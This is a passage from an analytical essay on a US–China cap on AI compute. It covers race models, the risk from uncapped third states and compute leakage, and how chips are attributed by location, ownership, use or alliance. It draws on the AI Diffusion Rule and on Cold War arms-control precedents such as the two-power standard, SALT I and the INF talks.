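*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is also the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

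If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), provided μ is less than en. With μ and e both equal to 1, it is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the figures are 67% and 83%. When capabilities are unknown, n and e matter only through their product, so doubling the number of teams raises the risk as much as doubling the enmity between them.

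Adding teams can also make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, where skill matters far more than skimping on safety, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. With μ = 1, the same change raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends this model by calculating each competitor's expected payoff from the race. Each of n equal firms wins with probability 1/n, and its expected payoff falls further as all firms take less care. With full information and μ and e at 1, a firm's expected payoff is 0.17 in a race of two and 0.03 in a race of five. The existing leaders would therefore both benefit from keeping newcomers out, even if they dislike each other.

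In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share a market in proportion to how fast they develop. Teams that skip safety work move faster but may get caught and earn nothing. If skipping it doubles a team's speed, a team that does so against one careful rival gets two thirds of the market instead of half. In a single round, a 25% chance of getting caught would cancel that advantage. Against nine careful rivals, the team's share rises from 10% to 18%, and canceling the advantage would take a 45% chance of getting caught. A third state outside a cap is in the same position as the team that skips safety work, except that it isn't inspected.

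In a more recent model, from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), labs choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, but the earliest lab is most likely to win the commercial prize. Each lab therefore keeps the whole benefit of its own speed and bears only part of the danger. Gan sets the risk of catastrophe with three labs at 75%, a judgment borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. The model then gives 53% for two labs and 81% for four or five. The risk stops rising at four labs because they already spend as much compute on research as the model allows.

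Those percentages depend heavily on the assumed 75%, but the direction is the same in most of these models. The models probably overstate what third states would add, because they treat all competitors as equals. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same range of capability, and Gan gives every lab the same compute. A country with 2% of the world's chips would probably add less than a competitor the size of the United States.

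Gan also runs the model with one lab holding back while its rivals stay free, but none of these models appears to include a cap that binds several competitors and leaves others free. Models of agreements to hold back, by contrast, tend to include the parties but no outsiders. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on how developers could agree to slow down, models two firms. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which studies a moratorium on superintelligence, also has two players and leaves larger numbers of players to future work.

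### Whether third states could catch up in time

Third states start far behind the US and China. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, reports data on 164 frontier models released in 2025. Of these, Chinese organisations released 79, American ones 68, and the rest of the world 17. Model counts are only a rough guide to compute, but they suggest that few countries could use a pause to overtake the US or China soon.

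How soon uncapped countries catch up depends on where their progress comes from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that stops and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas spreading from the leader. As it closes the gap, it has less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

Gan models only two countries, but a simpler version of the calculation, which holds the speed of research constant, also works for a third state. If u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, and it was keeping pace before the leader stopped, then

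catch-up time = original lag × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

A country two years behind that gets 80% of its progress from copying (u = 4) would need about four years to catch up, compared with two if it relied entirely on its own research.

Most third states are not keeping pace, so they would take longer to catch up. But a third state that kept buying chips would also speed up during the cap. In Gan's full model, a follower that stops along with the leader and secretly restarts after 24 months needs only 5.7 months to catch up, because its compute has grown in the meantime. A two-year cap would probably expire before any third state caught up, but a five-year cap might not. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan discusses, would have the United States and China pause frontier development for five years, from 2035 to 2040.

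The risk of being overtaken also depends on the type of cap. Gan finds that a follower never overtakes a leader that keeps advancing at least as fast as the follower's own research. Under a limit on chip stocks, American and Chinese developers could keep improving their methods, so third states would have to catch up with leaders that were still advancing. A complete halt would be riskier because the leaders would stop advancing.

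Even a country that overtook the leader might not stay ahead. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it. The follower then slows down because it has nobody to copy. The leader restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Whether a government should fear this depends on what the other country could do with a temporary lead.

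### How much compute would leak

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of compute leakage. The closest measured comparison is carbon leakage, which happens when a country's carbon limits cut emissions at home but raise them abroad. Economists express it as the share of the domestic cut that the foreign increase cancels.

Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed research on schemes that cap emissions and let firms trade permits. In 25 modelling studies, estimates of leakage ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. A negative figure means that foreign emissions also fell, for example because cleaner technology spread. Studies of actual outcomes found less leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled these studies and found no statistically significant effect on international trade, although many of the European studies covered years when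 vulnerable industries got free permits.

Two OECD working papers also report fairly low leakage rates. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* finds a median rate of about 3% and an average of 14% across 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. Rates are higher in small open economies. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* estimates that leakage through trade offset around 13% of domestic emissions cuts in cement and steel.

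In the example above, the parties together gave up 14. A leakage rate of 27% would move 3.8 of that to third states, close to the 4 in the table, and would raise each side's requirement by as much as 1.9 when w = 0.5. A rate of 3% would raise it by at most 0.2. The difference between these estimates matters more than most terms negotiators would argue over.

The evidence is reassuring except on investment. Chen and colleagues found that carbon caps push firms to invest elsewhere, and that this happened even under China's pilot schemes, where the average carbon price was only about $5 a tonne. Data centres could follow the same pattern, since a company barred from building at home can often serve the same customers from abroad. If Trump keeps his promise to stop American companies building data centres overseas, that would close part of this route.

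Carbon also leaks through prices. When capped countries burn less coal and oil, fuel gets cheaper and other countries burn more. The same could happen with chips. As an invented example, suppose manufacturers sell 5 million chips a year, 4 million of them to the United States and China, and a cap stops sales to those two countries. If manufacturers sold a quarter of those 4 million chips to third states instead, third states' purchases would double. A cap that required the parties to cut their existing stocks could also flood the second-hand market, unless the treaty made them destroy the surplus chips.

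Still, there are good reasons to expect less leakage from a compute cap, and one is that it could cover a larger share of the world total. In the modelling studies, covering another 10% of world emissions lowers the leakage rate by almost 5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues cite one estimate that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts. The 38 emissions trading schemes operating in 2025 together covered about 23% of world emissions, while the United States and China hold 80% of the world's chips in the invented example from earlier.

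The other reason is control of supply. Climate modellers find that including fuel exporters is especially important, and the equivalent for compute is the small group of places that make advanced chips. The US government already decides who may buy many of these chips. If it and its partners refused to sell the surplus, leakage would be small however much third states wanted to build.

Neither the United States nor China controls the whole supply chain for AI chips. The leading manufacturer, TSMC, is in Taiwan, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says any AI agreement must consider how to address Taiwan. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), chip-producing states take part in today's export controls because they share concerns about China's capabilities and are allied with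 the United States. The paper predicts that similar motives will support a wider agreement, and it argues that these states would not tolerate a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules. It also predicts that large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia will resent limits on their access.

That expectation seems optimistic for a bilateral cap. Producers would have to turn away friendly customers to protect a bargain with China, just as their two biggest markets shrank. Chinese chip makers would have the same incentive to sell abroad. So leakage would probably be low in the first year or two, while existing controls held, but become harder to prevent the longer the cap lasted.

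### Whether outsiders share the safety or undo it

Countries that gave up nothing would share in the lower risk of disaster, but they might not leave that benefit intact.

In Gan's model of three racing labs, one lab slowing down alone reduces risk by only 27% as much as a rule that slows all three. A US–China cap resembles restraint by two of the three. If the third kept racing at its old speed, the risk under Gan's formula would be about 39%, compared with 75% if all three raced and 6% if all three slowed. The US and China would get roughly half the benefit of a full agreement, and probably more in reality, because no third state is their equal.

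The third competitor might change its speed in response. In the model, when one lab slows a little, the others also slow if the prize for winning is large compared with what a lab keeps just by surviving, but they speed up if the prize is smaller. Leakage could therefore be negative for compute, as it sometimes is for carbon. For example, a government that started its AI programme only because it feared American or Chinese dominance might slow down once both had stopped.

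In Gan's two-country model, the benefit of a pause depends on whether the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's programme. If it can, a 24-month pause by both lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the risk with the same pause is 79%. Third states raise the same problem. A US–China cap could bring lasting safety if the two countries later used what they had learned to protect everyone, but otherwise it might only delay the danger until another country reached the same point.

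Some forms of restraint could make things worse. Gan tests a ceiling on the monthly risk that the leading country's AI development may create. When the follower is left out of the calculation, the ceiling lowers the risk posed by the leader's own programme from 75% to 65%. When the follower is racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down most at the late, dangerous stage and the follower catches up with weaker safety work.

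Carbon leakage is a poor guide to compute leakage, because the harm from compute may depend on thresholds. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm wherever a factory emits it, so a 27% leakage rate leaves 73% of the benefit. But if a dangerous AI system needs a cluster of 100,000 chips, 90,000 leaked chips in one country might do little harm, while another 10,000 might undo most of the cap's benefit.

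If better methods lower those thresholds, each leader will shift some of its concern from its rival to new programmes in other countries. In the example, a fall in w from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the United States' required benefit from 6.4 to 8, while the new programmes reduce the benefit the cap can deliver. A bilateral cap is therefore easiest to justify early, while the two leaders are still far ahead and worry mostly about each other.

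## Whose compute counts: location, ownership, use and alliance

The models so far assigned each chip to exactly one state. In practice, a chip can be in Malaysia, belong to an American cloud company and run a Chinese developer's training job, so a cap needs a rule, called the attribution basis, for deciding which country's total includes the chip. A location basis assigns a chip to the country where it is located, an ownership basis to the home country of the company that owns it, and a use basis to the home country of whoever runs work on it.

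*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study of nine large public cloud providers by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, uses a slightly different list: the compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the firms that supply the chips. Supplier nationality would be a strange basis for a cap because much of China's compute would count as American. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects US-designed chips to make up about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027, according to *China Bypasses US Sanctions Through the Clouds*, a report in the Russian trade publication ServerNews. Supplier nationality matters more in determining who can cut off supply.

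### Three hard cases

| Case | Location | Ownership | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company's data centre in the Gulf | Gulf state | United States | Whoever rents it |
| A Chinese firm renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia | Malaysia | The cloud company's home country | China |
| A European laboratory on American servers | Wherever the servers stand | United States | Europe |

Counting compute by location works badly in the Gulf. Suppose American companies moved 1 million H100-equivalents from Texas to Abu Dhabi. The American total would fall by 1 million, although engineers in California could still train models on the same chips remotely. Trump's promised ban on building abroad would prevent such a move, but only while the ban lasted.

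Counting compute by owner would close that gap, but a company could get round it by selling the chips to a local partner and renting them back. Ownership can also be unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that some of the compute it assigns to a technology company may belong jointly to outside investors or to the firm that developed the data centre. Interests are similarly mixed in the campus planned for Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 will build, and will operate with American partners. Epoch AI lists both G42 and US companies as users.

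Counting compute by location or ownership misses what Chinese developers use in Southeast Asia. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 more. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. All of this was legal when Tan wrote in May 2026.

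Renters can lose access to chips much more easily than owners. Under the American rule of 16 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to ship chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Officials judge a renter by its ultimate parent company, and they may treat a data centre that refuses to answer questions about its customers as a violator. The rule did not at first cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese firms could still rent chips there.

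Chinese negotiators could ask why rented chips that Washington can take away next year should count against them. The Americans could answer that a model trained on those chips still exists after the lease ends. Both would have a point, because the right way to count depends on the purpose of the cap. If the aim is to prevent a dangerous training run, the cap has to count chips by who uses them. But if the ratio is meant to describe what each side could rely on in a conflict, it should probably give rented chips less weight.

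If compute is counted by who uses it, the European laboratory's compute is European. A US–China cap would not limit it, and American cloud companies could keep buying chips to serve as many such customers as they liked. If compute is counted by who owns it, the same chips are American. A cloud company close to its limit might then drop the European laboratory to make room for an American customer, and the laboratory would lose access to the chips because of a treaty that no European government had signed.

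The EU is already trying to reduce this kind of dependence. Its Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is, according to Tech Policy Press.

Use is also the hardest basis to verify. Inspectors can visit a building and auditors can read company accounts, but cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, although Tan notes that they are technically able to. A customer who wants to hide a large training run can spread it over several clusters and rent each through a different shell company.

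A treaty could apply all three tests and count a chip against a party if any one of them assigns it to that party. An American-owned chip in Malaysia that a Chinese firm rents would then count in full against both the United States and China. The two totals together would exceed the real number of chips, but this would not matter if each country had its own limit. Both governments would also have a reason to discourage such rentals, because each rental would use up part of both allowances. A limit on the ratio between the two totals would be harder to run this way, since one lease could change both totals.

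### How the shares change with the basis

The newest estimate by location, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records and chip production data. It reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself) and about 18% everywhere else. The American share of new compute is growing, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's figures. It was 60% to 63% each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

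The gap is wider when compute is counted by ownership. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI puts the combined share of five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total.

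There is an estimate of how much compute China uses, but no matching one for the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The 2.8 million figure is 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide, which would leave at most 86% for American users.

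| Basis | Period | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, all chips supplied since 2022 | To mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 |
| Location, known large clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Ownership | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | About 14 |
| Use | April 2026 | At most 86% | About 14% | At most 6 |

Some of the differences come from dates and methods, but ChinaTalk's estimate shows that the basis for counting also matters. It includes 460,000 H100-equivalents that China bought legally from foreign firms, 904,000 that Chinese companies made, 452,000 that were smuggled in and just over 1 million that Chinese customers rented abroad. A register of legally acquired chips would show 1.4 million, or 7% of the world total. A perfect inspection of Chinese territory would find 1.8 million, or 9%. Adding the compute rented abroad brings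 China's share to 14%, twice what the register would show.

A government's preferred count would depend on how the treaty used it. If the treaty froze the measured ratio, American negotiators would want the ownership count, at about 14 to 1, and Chinese negotiators would want the older cluster count, at 5 to 1. If both countries had the same ceiling, China might switch to ownership, because the chips it rents would no longer count towards its total. The United States might prefer location, because its companies' foreign data centres would not count towards its own.

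In November ChinaTalk lowered its estimate of the rented share of China's compute from more than a third to about a fifth. But it also estimated that rented clusters make up a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. In April it had thought that long-distance delays probably made rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. The November view fits better with Tan's account of what Alibaba and ByteDance have done.

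The Institute for Progress estimates a higher total, according to ServerNews. It puts China's access at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including about 1 million rented, and forecasts 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented. If Washington enforces its November rule, the 2027 forecast for rented compute will probably be too high.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a range that shows how little anyone outside the cloud companies knows about these rentals. The upper figure is all the compute she thinks providers could have available to rent, and she considers the lower figure more likely.

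The other counts have large gaps too:

- The cluster data behind the 75% and 15% figures covered only 10–20% of the world's total in March 2025, according to Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese part as a lower bound.
- The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's compute would be smuggled.
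- Epoch AI's newest count by user, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), covers five leading developers instead of countries.

The unit used to count compute is also debatable. China received 18% of the world's chips by number, according to Banyan Hill, but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for this but ignores memory. Nvidia's H20, for example, scores low on this measure but may run trained models better than an H100, according to ChinaTalk.

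Little compute lies outside the United States and China, and it is unevenly spread. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes Europe has about 5% of the world total. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a census of 225 cloud regions, or groups of linked data centres. The census found AI chips in 132 of them, across only 33 countries, so most governments have no AI cloud region on their territory to offer either side.

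### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States once wrote a worldwide quota system that combined location with ownership. The Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule controlled exports of advanced AI chips by sorting countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, were in the top tier and faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could expect refusals.

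Most of the world was in the middle tier, including the Gulf states, India and 17 of the EU's 27 members. Each of these countries had a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its quota, and a local company that met American security standards could apply for a much larger allowance of its own.

Headquarters mattered because companies based in top-tier countries could get a separate status that let them build in middle-tier countries without using up those countries' quotas. In return, a company had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

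Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents. Under these limits, it could have placed up to 1.25 million in the middle tier and up to 350,000 in any one country there, seven times the country's basic quota. The five large American companies have roughly 14 million between them. If all five had used their full 7% in the same country, it would have hosted almost 1 million. The rule therefore let a middle-tier country host a lot of American-owned compute while owning fairly little itself.

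The percentages also limited where compute went, but not the total amount. If Google doubled its worldwide compute, its allowance in each middle-tier country would double too. A cap meant to reduce danger would also need an absolute limit.

The 75% requirement counted a chip in Japan the same as a chip in Texas, so the rule treated the top tier as something like an allied bloc. The requirement to keep half at home shows that Washington trusted its allies' territory slightly less than its own. Chinese negotiators could still cite the rule as evidence that American officials regard compute in allied countries as being on the American side.

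The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect and made individual deals instead. One would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*. Each year's imports would be ten times the basic quota under the old rule.

The rule is a useful model for drafting a cap but weak evidence that one would work, because nobody had to comply with it and no foreign government had agreed to it. Washington could have imposed it only because other countries wanted American chips, and that demand gives Washington no similar power over China's own chip production.

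### Counting allies as one bloc

Allied bloc accounting adds allies' compute to a party's own when a treaty measures or caps that party's share. To see why this causes disagreement, suppose the United States holds 75 units of compute, China 15 and a third state 10. These are close to the shares in the 2025 cluster data.

| How the third state counts | United States or its bloc | China or its bloc | Ratio |
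|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| As American | 85 | 15 | 5.67 |
| As Chinese | 75 | 25 | 3 |

The worst-case ratio is 5.67 for China and 3 for the United States. If each side plans for its own worst case, they can disagree about the ratio even when they agree on the facts about every chip.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute falls by 40% if the third state sides with China but rises by only 13% if it sides with the United States, because its 10 units would raise China's total by 67% and the American total by 13%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average ratio is 4.33, compared with 5 if the third state did not exist. Uncertainty about its loyalty therefore hurts the leading party, provided governments care about ratios, as Mosher thinks they do. Measured by subtraction, the two changes are equal, since the lead of 60 units becomes either 70 or 50.

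The difference also affects what each side would have to give up. To keep the ratio at 5 when the third state counts as American, the United States would have to cut its own holdings from 75 to 65. If the third state counts as Chinese, China would have to cut its own holdings from 15 to 5.

The case for counting allies' compute assumes that they would share it in a crisis. Sharing would be technically easy, because an ally could give American developers access over the internet without moving any hardware. American analysts already see allied capacity as a way to overcome shortages at home. Egan recommends making Australia and the United Kingdom trusted partners in frontier AI, partly because they could relieve American bottlenecks. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* sets out plans for building AI infrastructure across "the free world". A Chinese official who read either could reasonably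 add allied chips to the American total.

But an ally's chips already have users. To lend a large share of them to American developers, the British government would have to take capacity away from its own companies and researchers, and it might not agree that the crisis justified this. Egan also reports that even close allies have called for AI compute that does not come from the United States. If the third state in the example had a one-half probability of sharing its chips, the United States would have an expected 80 units and a ratio of 5.33.

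This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about China's own holdings. ChinaTalk estimates Chinese compute at between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100-equivalents. If American compute is held fixed, the US–China ratio differs by a factor of 2.7 between the two ends of that range. Negotiators would probably gain more from a good count of Chinese chips than from settling whether to count British chips as American.

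A second premise, that a party can answer for its allies, is doubtful. The United States cannot sign a treaty on behalf of Japan. Suppose it accepts a limit of 85 units for its bloc, and an ally then expands from 10 units to 15. The United States would have to cut its own compute to 70 units or break the treaty, even though it had bought no new chips. An ally could use this to extract concessions.

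Washington has some influence over what its allies buy, because it could refuse to export more chips and already has the power to attach conditions to chip exports. Tan expects other countries to object to any attempt to extend this control to foreign cloud services, because they would lose revenue and the United States would gain more authority over infrastructure on their soil. Export controls also can't remove chips that an ally already owns. If the allies signed the cap themselves, Washington would not have to be responsible for them, but each would bargain over its own share.

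Bloc accounting would also make open alliances less attractive. Each ally's compute would use up part of the leader's allowance, so the leader would have reason to prefer allies that own very little. If the 10-unit state wanted to join China's side under a bloc limit of 15, China would have to scrap 10 of its own 15 units or turn the state away. The state could escape the limit by declaring itself neutral, even if it quietly kept its old ties.

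If the treaty does not count allies' chips, it rewards moving chips to them. Suppose the United States transfers 10 units to its ally. The official ratio falls from 5 to 4.33, although the United States and its ally together still hold 85 units. If the United States then buys 10 more to return to its own limit, the official ratio returns to 5. The United States and its ally now hold 95 units, which is 6.33 times China's total.

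A narrower rule would count compute in an allied country only when a party's companies own it or that party's developers use it. Moving chips to an ally would then lower a party's count only if the ally actually took control of them. Chips that an ally owned and used for its own programme would stay out of the American total, and China would have to accept some risk that they would help the United States in a crisis. This seems a better compromise than full bloc accounting, although it depends on the ownership and rental records that are hardest to obtain.

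### Fewer outsiders, sharper rivalry

If both sides brought all their allies under a cap, they would no longer lose ground to an uncapped third state. In the earlier example, the United States gave up 10 units and China 4, while a third state added 4. If the third state joined the American bloc and stopped adding compute, each bloc would have only one rival, so w, the share of its concern that falls on that rival, would rise to 1.

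| Case (r = 1) | Benefit the United States needs | Benefit China needs | Gap | Effect of shifting one unit of the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third state uncapped, w = 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Third state uncapped, w = 0.9 | 6.8 | −4.6 | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| Two capped blocs, w = 1 | 6 | −6 | 12 | 2 |

Both sides now need a smaller safety benefit than when the third state was free to build, but they have more reason to fight over how to divide the burden. Shifting one unit of the burden now changes the benefit each side needs by 2, because every unit one side gives up is a gain for its only rival.

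The rivalry also returns in any side deals attached to the cap, such as easier chip licences in exchange for rare earth minerals. These are ordinary exchanges of gains, so Snidal's result applies, and two blocs would tolerate less inequality in the terms than three separate states would. Mosher's argument about states that merge supports the same conclusion.

How much harder blocs make it to divide the burden depends on how much third states had been diluting the US–China rivalry. If w is already about 0.9, as seems likely for Washington and Beijing, forming blocs makes the burden only slightly harder to divide. The bigger obstacle would be getting a dozen or more allies to accept limits that two other governments had negotiated. If new AI powers emerge and w falls towards 0.5, an uncapped outsider would be more dangerous, but pushing it into a bloc would also do more to revive the two-party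 contest.

Some important countries also belong to neither side. Egan wants Washington to draw swing states closer, with Brazil and India as priorities. Under bloc limits, a country like India would have good reason to join neither bloc, since it could keep buying chips only if neither counted it. That would again leave a country outside the cap.

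## How arms control treaties counted allies

Cold War negotiators argued for two decades over whether an ally's weapons should count. In 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on numerical limits but not on what they meant. In the 1980s Soviet leaders insisted that British and French missiles count, then dropped the demand. In 1990 both sides accepted limits on whole alliances, and the Warsaw Pact dissolved the next year. Long before these treaties, the British government had a rule for adding up possible opponents.

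### Britain's two-power standard

From 1889, Britain aimed to meet a two-power standard, meaning a navy at least as strong as the next two largest combined. A minister recently repeated this definition to Parliament (UK Defence Journal, *Minister rules out two power standard for Royal Navy*). Lord George Hamilton, who ran the navy, told MPs in 1890 that his shipbuilding programme would meet the standard by 1894 (*British and Foreign Navies*, in Hansard, Parliament's official record).

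Britain's two-power standard compared its navy with the next two largest combined, whether or not those two countries were allies. Hansard records that in May 1889 a speaker in the Commons quoted estimates of armoured tonnage for the following April: 311,000 tons for Britain, 184,000 for France, 100,000 for Italy and 73,000 for Russia. Britain would therefore lead the next two navies, the French and the Italian, by about 10%. But Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, so it was unlikely to fight alongside France. Against France and Russia, which formed an alliance a few years later, the lead would be 21%. Counting by size exaggerated the threat, but the British did not have to rewrite the rule whenever alliances changed.

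Two rivals cannot both follow such a rule. If Britain must match France plus Russia, and France must match Britain plus Russia, both can succeed only if Russia has no navy. Hansard records that a critic in the debate of 6 May 1889 asked where the policy would end if France built more ships in reply. France and Russia did both increase their naval spending (Haas and Witkoski 2023). American and Chinese negotiators would have the same problem if each counted every uncommitted country's chips as the other side's.

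### SALT I and allied submarines

The Interim Agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), signed on 26 May 1972, froze American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years. Its protocol allowed the United States up to 44 modern missile submarines with 710 launchers, and the Soviet Union up to 62 with 950 (*Interim Agreement*, 1972, Federation of American Scientists copy). To reach those ceilings, each side had to scrap one older launcher for each new one, for a total of 54 American and 210 Soviet launchers.

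Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, justified the higher Soviet number by adding nine British and French submarines to the 41 American ones.

| Count in May 1972 | United States or NATO | Soviet ceiling | Soviet lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, American only | 41 | 62 | 51% |
| Submarines, with allies | 50 | 62 | 24% |
| Launchers, American only | 656 | 950 | 45% |
| Launchers, with allies | 800 | 950 | 19% |

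The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, a briefing for President Nixon, says his envoys replied to Brezhnev that they had no right to tell allies what to do. They would negotiate the numbers but not accept Brezhnev's reason for them, though he was free to state it on his own. They also wanted no mention of NATO in the text, because the allies would be upset to be named in an agreement between two other countries.

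Nine days before the signing, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, stated that the Soviet Union agreed to the United States and its NATO allies having up to 50 submarines with 800 launchers between them. If the allies went beyond the submarines they had in service or under construction at signature, he said, the Soviet Union would have the right to a corresponding increase. This was a claim to a matching right, which lets a party exceed its limit because a state outside the treaty has built up. He added that the ceilings only partly made up for the Soviet disadvantage, and that later talks should deal with American submarine bases abroad. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, replied on 24 May that the United States did not accept the validity of these considerations. Both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing.

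The Soviet Union got limits that roughly fitted its count of allied submarines, but no clause recognised that count. Semenov's total of 50 for NATO assumed 41 American submarines, but the protocol allowed the United States 44, so NATO could have reached 53 without any US ally building one. The right he claimed to match increases covered only growth in the allies' fleets, so it would not have applied to the three extra American submarines.

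This ambiguity allowed the two sides to sign at the summit, but it left two problems for later. First, if Britain or France had launched extra submarines, Soviet leaders would have claimed the right to a 63rd submarine, the Americans would have called that a violation, and the agreement had no rule for deciding who was right. Second, several senators objected that the agreement gave the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States. They would approve it only with a statement that future agreements must give both sides roughly equal quotas, which made it harder to give the Soviet Union a visible allowance for allied forces again.

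Soviet officials seem to have viewed their heaviest missiles as compensation for American nuclear forces near Soviet borders. A 1986 briefing, which the historian Holloway published in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, claims that talks in 1974 gave the Soviet Union grounds for keeping those missiles while the question of the American forces was unresolved. SALT II, signed in 1979, set equal overall limits and dealt with help to allies through a non-circumvention clause.

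### British and French missiles in the INF talks

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could reach most of Western Europe. NATO planned to respond by deploying 572 American Pershing II and cruise missiles from the end of 1983. In the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), President Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its intermediate-range missiles, according to Time's *Communists*.

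Soviet negotiators wanted the Soviet Union and NATO each to reduce to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft, with British and French forces counted in NATO's 300. Britain and France had 162 missiles, which would have left only 138 for all American systems and the allies' aircraft. In a December 1982 statement, the White House objected that this would let the Soviet Union keep its monopoly over the United States in longer-range missiles (Reagan Library, 1982).

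Days later Yuri Andropov, who had just succeeded Brezhnev, offered to cut the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe from 250 to about 162, the combined number of British and French missiles (Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*). This made the two sides equal if allies counted, but the United States itself would have had no such missiles in Europe against the Soviet Union's 162. Equal numbers of missiles also didn't mean equal firepower, since 162 SS-20s carried 486 warheads.

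The American government rejected the offer outright, and the British agreed. Francis Pym, the foreign secretary, told the Commons that the talks were about parity between the United States and the Soviet Union (Hansard, 1982). In the Lords, Lord Belstead called the offer "bogus" because it traded Soviet intermediate-range missiles for British and French strategic ones, which belonged in a separate negotiation (Hansard, 1982). President François Mitterrand of France said of the Soviet demand, "I will remain deaf" (Time's *Diplomacy*).

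Belstead's objection was reasonable, because Britain and France had missiles as a last resort for their own survival, and neither wanted two larger powers to decide how many it needed. But the Soviet complaint was reasonable too, since a warhead from a British submarine would do as much damage as one from an American base in Germany.

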